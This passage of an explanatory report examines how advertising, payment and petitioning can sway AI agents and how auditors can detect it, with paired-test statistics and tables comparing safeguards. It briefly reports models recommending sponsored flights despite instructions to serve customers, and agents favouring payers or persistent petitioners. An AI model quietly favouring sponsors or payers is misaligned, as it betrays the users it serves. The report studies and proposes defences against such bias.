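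EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT handles advertisements, using separate models and code from those that write the reply. The software turns the conversation into search queries to find possible advertisements. A language model picks candidates, an auction sets the placement and price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction. The advertisement appears below the reply. If information passes only from the conversation to the advertisement, ChatGPT avoids the problem in the drug experiment, where the advertisement was part of the text the model read.

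Separate code can't rule out every influence, because a company could train the model that writes the replies to steer people towards subjects that advertisers pay more for, without showing it an advertisement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. It also bars using system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

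Other companies set different limits. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared official statements as of May 2026.

| Service | Advertising or sales | How the company describes the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisements below replies on the free and cheapest plans | Labelled, separate from the reply and without influence on it |
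| Claude | None | No sponsored links beside conversations, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, inside the AI summary | Google's existing auction systems rank the advertisements |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases | An algorithm ranks the products, and advertisers can't pay to appear among them |

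Anthropic's promise not to run advertising is the easiest to check, because a single sponsored link would break it, but it may be hard to keep. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *prompt response* (2026), an assistant professor of advertising doubts that a chatbot company can rule out advertising forever, given the cost of building its models. Google separates advertising from the answer the least, since an advertisement can appear inside the summary. Perplexity's rule covers advertisers, but a company that earned commission on sales could follow it and still have a reason to rank some products higher.

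These promises also cover only the companies' own products, so a booking site can build an assistant on the same models without making any such promise. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to certain transparency principles in ChatGPT but only encouraged outside developers to follow them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the October 2026 version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, so a developer's instructions still take priority over the user's.

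The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity a strong default, but developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, according to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. A travel site could presumably use that freedom to promote its sponsors, unless another rule stopped it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that people can find out how well the models follow it only by using them.

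### Can outsiders check the promises?

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), examines who sees ChatGPT's advertisements. The three had published an audit with Ro Encarnación in August that used 91 simulated accounts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements, and that most of the ones they saw were for consumer goods. If advertisements influenced ChatGPT's answers, poorer users would therefore bear more of the harm, and they are also the least able to pay for a plan without advertising.

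Who sees an advertisement is a separate matter from whether it changes the reply above it. Qiu and Mei define that second effect as a difference between two probabilities:

Influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The term do(π) means somebody has intervened to promote the product, and do(∅) means nobody has. If ChatGPT would name a hotel in 30% of such conversations with the promotion and 20% without it, the influence is 10 percentage points.

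An outside auditor could run part of this comparison using OpenAI's settings. When OpenAI began testing advertisements, it said free users could opt out of them in exchange for fewer daily messages. The auditor could ask the same questions from free accounts with advertising on and off, and count how often each brand comes up. If both kinds of account use the same model and have similar histories, a consistent difference would be good evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise.

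Finding no difference would rule out only the influence that OpenAI's setting switches off. If a company had trained the model itself to favour advertisers, both accounts would get the same biased answers. To detect that, an auditor would need a version of the model without the commercial training, which only the company could supply. Software is already quite good at spotting advertising text inserted into a reply, but Qiu and Mei argue that researchers still lack methods for detecting subtler influence, such as how a chatbot frames a whole category of products.

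Even a perfect separation wouldn't stop sellers from paying specialists to rewrite the web pages that a chatbot reads.

### Withholding payment and contact history

An operator can delete payment records, donor status and contact history from the data before the software scores a case. Deleting a fact is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it. In the résumé tests, such an instruction removed only part of GPT-4o's preference for its own writing.

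But other data can carry the same information. Suppose a hospital trains software on its past decisions about early appointments. Among equally ill patients, it gave early appointments to 60% of 500 donors and 40% of 500 non-donors. The hospital deletes donor status but keeps postcodes, and 90% of the donors live in one wealthy district, compared with 10% of the non-donors.

Patients from that district got early appointments 58% of the time (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%), and patients from elsewhere 42%. Software that learns these rates will give donors an average chance of 56.4% and non-donors 43.6%. Deleting the donation field therefore reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.8, which leaves almost two-thirds of the favouritism in place.

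The American health score had the same problem with race, and changing what it predicted helped much more than leaving race out had. The hospital in the example could likewise train its software to predict how urgent each case was, as judged by doctors who didn't know who had donated.

Contact history is hard to hide from an agent that reads customers' messages. A customer may write "as I have told you five times", and the agent can infer repeated contact from the length of the file. The operator could have a separate program extract the facts and pass only those to the agent that decides. But that program might drop something relevant, such as the fact that a parcel is still missing a week later.

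To find proxies for payment, an operator can train a second model to predict from the remaining data which applicants paid. If it predicts better than chance, the data still contains information about who paid. Some of that data may also bear on merit, so the operator shouldn't necessarily delete all of it. For example, older patients may donate more and also need more care. The operator should also keep the payment records in a separate file, because auditors need them to check whether applicants who paid do better.

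### Running a paired test

A paired test can find favouritism that arrives through a proxy or that nobody intended. An auditor could run one on a grant scorer or a refund agent like this:

1. Collect realistic cases, including many close calls, where a small advantage could change the decision.
2. Make two copies of each case and change only one thing, such as whether the applicant pays for a premium plan.
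3. Submit the copies separately and in random order, so that neither affects the other.
4. Count the pairs in which only the paying applicant won and those in which only the other one did.
5. Submit some identical copies as well, to learn how often the system contradicts itself.

AI agents can make many of the submissions needed for an audit. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes audits in which an LLM acts as users whose profiles come from survey data. The LLM may have biases of its own, but they cancel out when the auditor compares two conditions, provided the LLM plays the same person and behaves the same way in both. If it wrote more confidently whenever its persona had a premium plan, for example, the comparison would be unreliable.

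The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a system approves 50% of ordinary applicants and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 55% for those who pay. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the two groups contain unrelated cases, each group needs:

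n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The auditor therefore needs about 3,120 cases in total. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about four times as many, because the required number of cases is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

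Matched pairs usually need fewer, since a strong application is strong in both copies and the comparison removes that variation. If d is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, the number of pairs is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × d / (p₂ − p₁)²

If payment changes 5% of all decisions from refusal to approval and nothing else changes, then d, the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, is 0.05, and the auditor needs about 160 pairs to detect the effect. If the system also contradicts itself at random, so that d is 0.15, the auditor needs about 470. When d reaches 0.5, the auditor needs about 1,570, and pairing no longer helps. Refund agents often decide the same ambiguous case differently the second time, so auditing them can take more pairs.

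Suppose an auditor submits 400 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair has paid. The system approves both applications in 180 pairs and refuses both in 164. It approves only the payer in 38 pairs and only the other applicant in 18, so its approval rate is 54.5% for payers and 49.5% for the others. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes, gives (38 − 18)² / (38 + 18) ≈ 7.1. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so it is good evidence that payment helps. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared two groups of 400 would have found the same five-point gap inconclusive.

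Finding no differences doesn't prove that payment has no effect. If none of 300 pairs differ, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would be 10,000 decisions a year for an operator that makes a million. The test also covers only what the auditor changed. An auditor who varied the hotel's commission wouldn't notice that the system rewards expensive photographs, but could detect this with a second test that used better photographs of the same room.

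### One channel, a log and a second check

A customer refused by a chat agent can open a new chat, send an email or phone, and each attempt is another chance to reach an agent that gives in. The operator can link all of these attempts to one case record, so that a new chat starts from the earlier decision and the reasons for it.

The operator should log every contact about a decision, including calls to staff and executives. A useful entry would give the date, who made contact and for whom, what they asked for, which facts they added, and whether the decision changed. The operator can then use the log to calculate how often decisions change after contact that added no relevant facts, and to check whether people who hire representatives win more exceptions than people who write for themselves.

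The agent that decides shouldn't see the log, or contact history would get back into the decision. This may take some care with agents that have a memory. Mowshowitz explains that the October 2026 Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to use a person's history to adapt to them where appropriate, without overgeneralising. That suits a personal assistant, but a refund agent that adapted to a customer's history of complaints would reward complaining, so its operator would need to give it different instructions.

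Exceptions need a separate check because they are what petitioners ask for. The check can be weak if it shares the first agent's weaknesses. The supervising agent in Project Vend did, and Anthropic thought other added procedures had helped more. A better check would have a different model or a person decide from the facts, without seeing the petitioner's pleas, and would limit how many exceptions they can grant before somebody reviews the rule.

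No trial has measured what these measures achieve together, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and on that one shop. An influential petitioner can still get around them by telephoning an executive who leaves the call out of the log. And if the only channel is an online form, someone who can't use it has no way to correct a mistake, so the channel has to include help by telephone or in person.

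### Whose side is the agent on?

Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, which means putting those people's interests ahead of their own. An operator could give an AI shopping or travel agent a similar duty to its user. If a user asked for the cheapest flight to Mumbai, the agent would then recommend it, however much another airline had paid to be recommended instead.

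Telling a model in its prompt to consider only the customer isn't enough, because some models given that instruction still recommended the sponsored flight. Concrete requests protected users better, as when Maier and colleagues asked for a table and the cheapest acceptable flight. An operator that wants its agent to be loyal to customers should therefore give it checkable rules, such as always showing the cheapest suitable option, and run paired tests to see whether it follows them.

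The first value that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec sets for its models is faithfulness to human intent, which 林 explains covers the intentions of OpenAI, developers and users. In the 2025 version, OpenAI defended giving developers broad latitude by arguing that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. An assistant that refuses to answer may well lose users to competitors, but one that quietly favours sponsors is less likely to lose them, because many users don't notice.

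A person may also talk to agents that serve different interests in a single session. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September 2026 of "Sponsored Agents", which businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an advertisement in ChatGPT. Such an agent can reasonably promote its sponsor, as a shop assistant does. The risk is that a user who has just had neutral advice from ChatGPT will trust the sponsored agent in the same way.

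An agent that allocates something among many people shouldn't be loyal to any one of them. A triage agent can't put each of 40 waiting patients first, and a grant scorer loyal to each applicant would give them all top marks. These agents should be impartial toward the people they assess and loyal to the system's purpose, such as treating the sickest patients first. But stating that purpose doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the bribery game, some leaders told to put the group first were still lenient to members who offered payments.

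Loyal agents can make petitioning worse. A customer's agent might send a shop 40 polite messages about one kettle, and could keep sending them indefinitely. People with stronger agents would probably get more, as they did in Project Deal, and people with no agent would have nobody to press their case.

### Letting auditors inside

Outside auditors mostly work with invented users, which researchers call sock puppets. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes how scripts imitate real users while researchers record what the platform recommends. This method lets people study a system whose code and data are secret, but it is slow and expensive.

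*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, illustrates the limits of such audits. The researchers had to keep the platform from banning their accounts, imitate real locations and browsers, and watch the software continuously. They covered only four topics in one location over ten days. Their accounts were new and had one interest each, whereas real teenagers have many interests and long histories.

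Researchers who test a platform with fake accounts usually hide that the accounts are fake, because the platform might treat them differently if it knew. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses how laws against fraud can hinder this research. An operator could remove much of the legal risk by giving researchers written permission to use test accounts.

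An auditor inside the company could run a much better test. The operator would provide a copy of the system with the real system prompt, input fields, ranking weights and the code that runs after the model. The auditor could then replay thousands of past cases, changing only the payment field, and compare the decisions without affecting any applicant. Even the 12,500 or so unrelated cases needed to detect a 2.5-point effect would be easy to run.

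Access to the settings matters because partial access can leave the main question unanswered, as the gaps in X's released code did. The best evidence that fuller access works comes from Obermeyer and colleagues. They had much more access to the health software and its data, so they could both find the bias and test a remedy.

An audit of a copy of the system can fail if the operator supplies a copy that behaves better than the system it runs, or changes the settings a week later. To prevent this, the operator could record which version made each decision, and the auditor could pick past decisions at random and check that the copy reproduces them, allowing for ordinary variation. Operators have a fair reason to limit what auditors take away, because patients' records and trade secrets need protection, but they can also use this as an excuse to show auditors very little.

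*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators require regular independent audits of AI advertising. It also proposes keeping the staff who optimise advertising strictly apart from those who shape the model's behaviour. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to please it, so a regulator could go further by choosing the auditors itself and charging operators a fee to pay for them.

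### How the safeguards compare

Most of these safeguards address payments to the operator or petitioning. Auditors can detect the effects of spending on applications, but reducing those effects usually requires changing how applicants compete, for example through the caps and lotteries that some research funders have considered.

| Safeguard | Routes it affects | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
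|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping revenue out of the answer | Blocks paying the operator | Good in experiments, but hard to confirm in deployed products | Training can favour advertisers without showing the model any advertisements |
| Withholding payment and contact data | Reduces the effect of paying and petitioning | Mixed | Proxies carry the same information |
| Paired tests | Detect all three routes but block none | Strong | They miss anything the auditor didn't vary |
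| One channel, a log and a separate check | Reduce the effect of petitioning | Weak, mostly reasoning and one office shop | Influential people go around the channel |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Reduces the effect of paying | Weak for general instructions, better for concrete rules | It doesn't suit agents that allocate among many people, and it may increase petitioning |
| Auditor access to production settings | Helps detect all three routes | Good, but mainly from one health score | The operator controls what the auditor sees |
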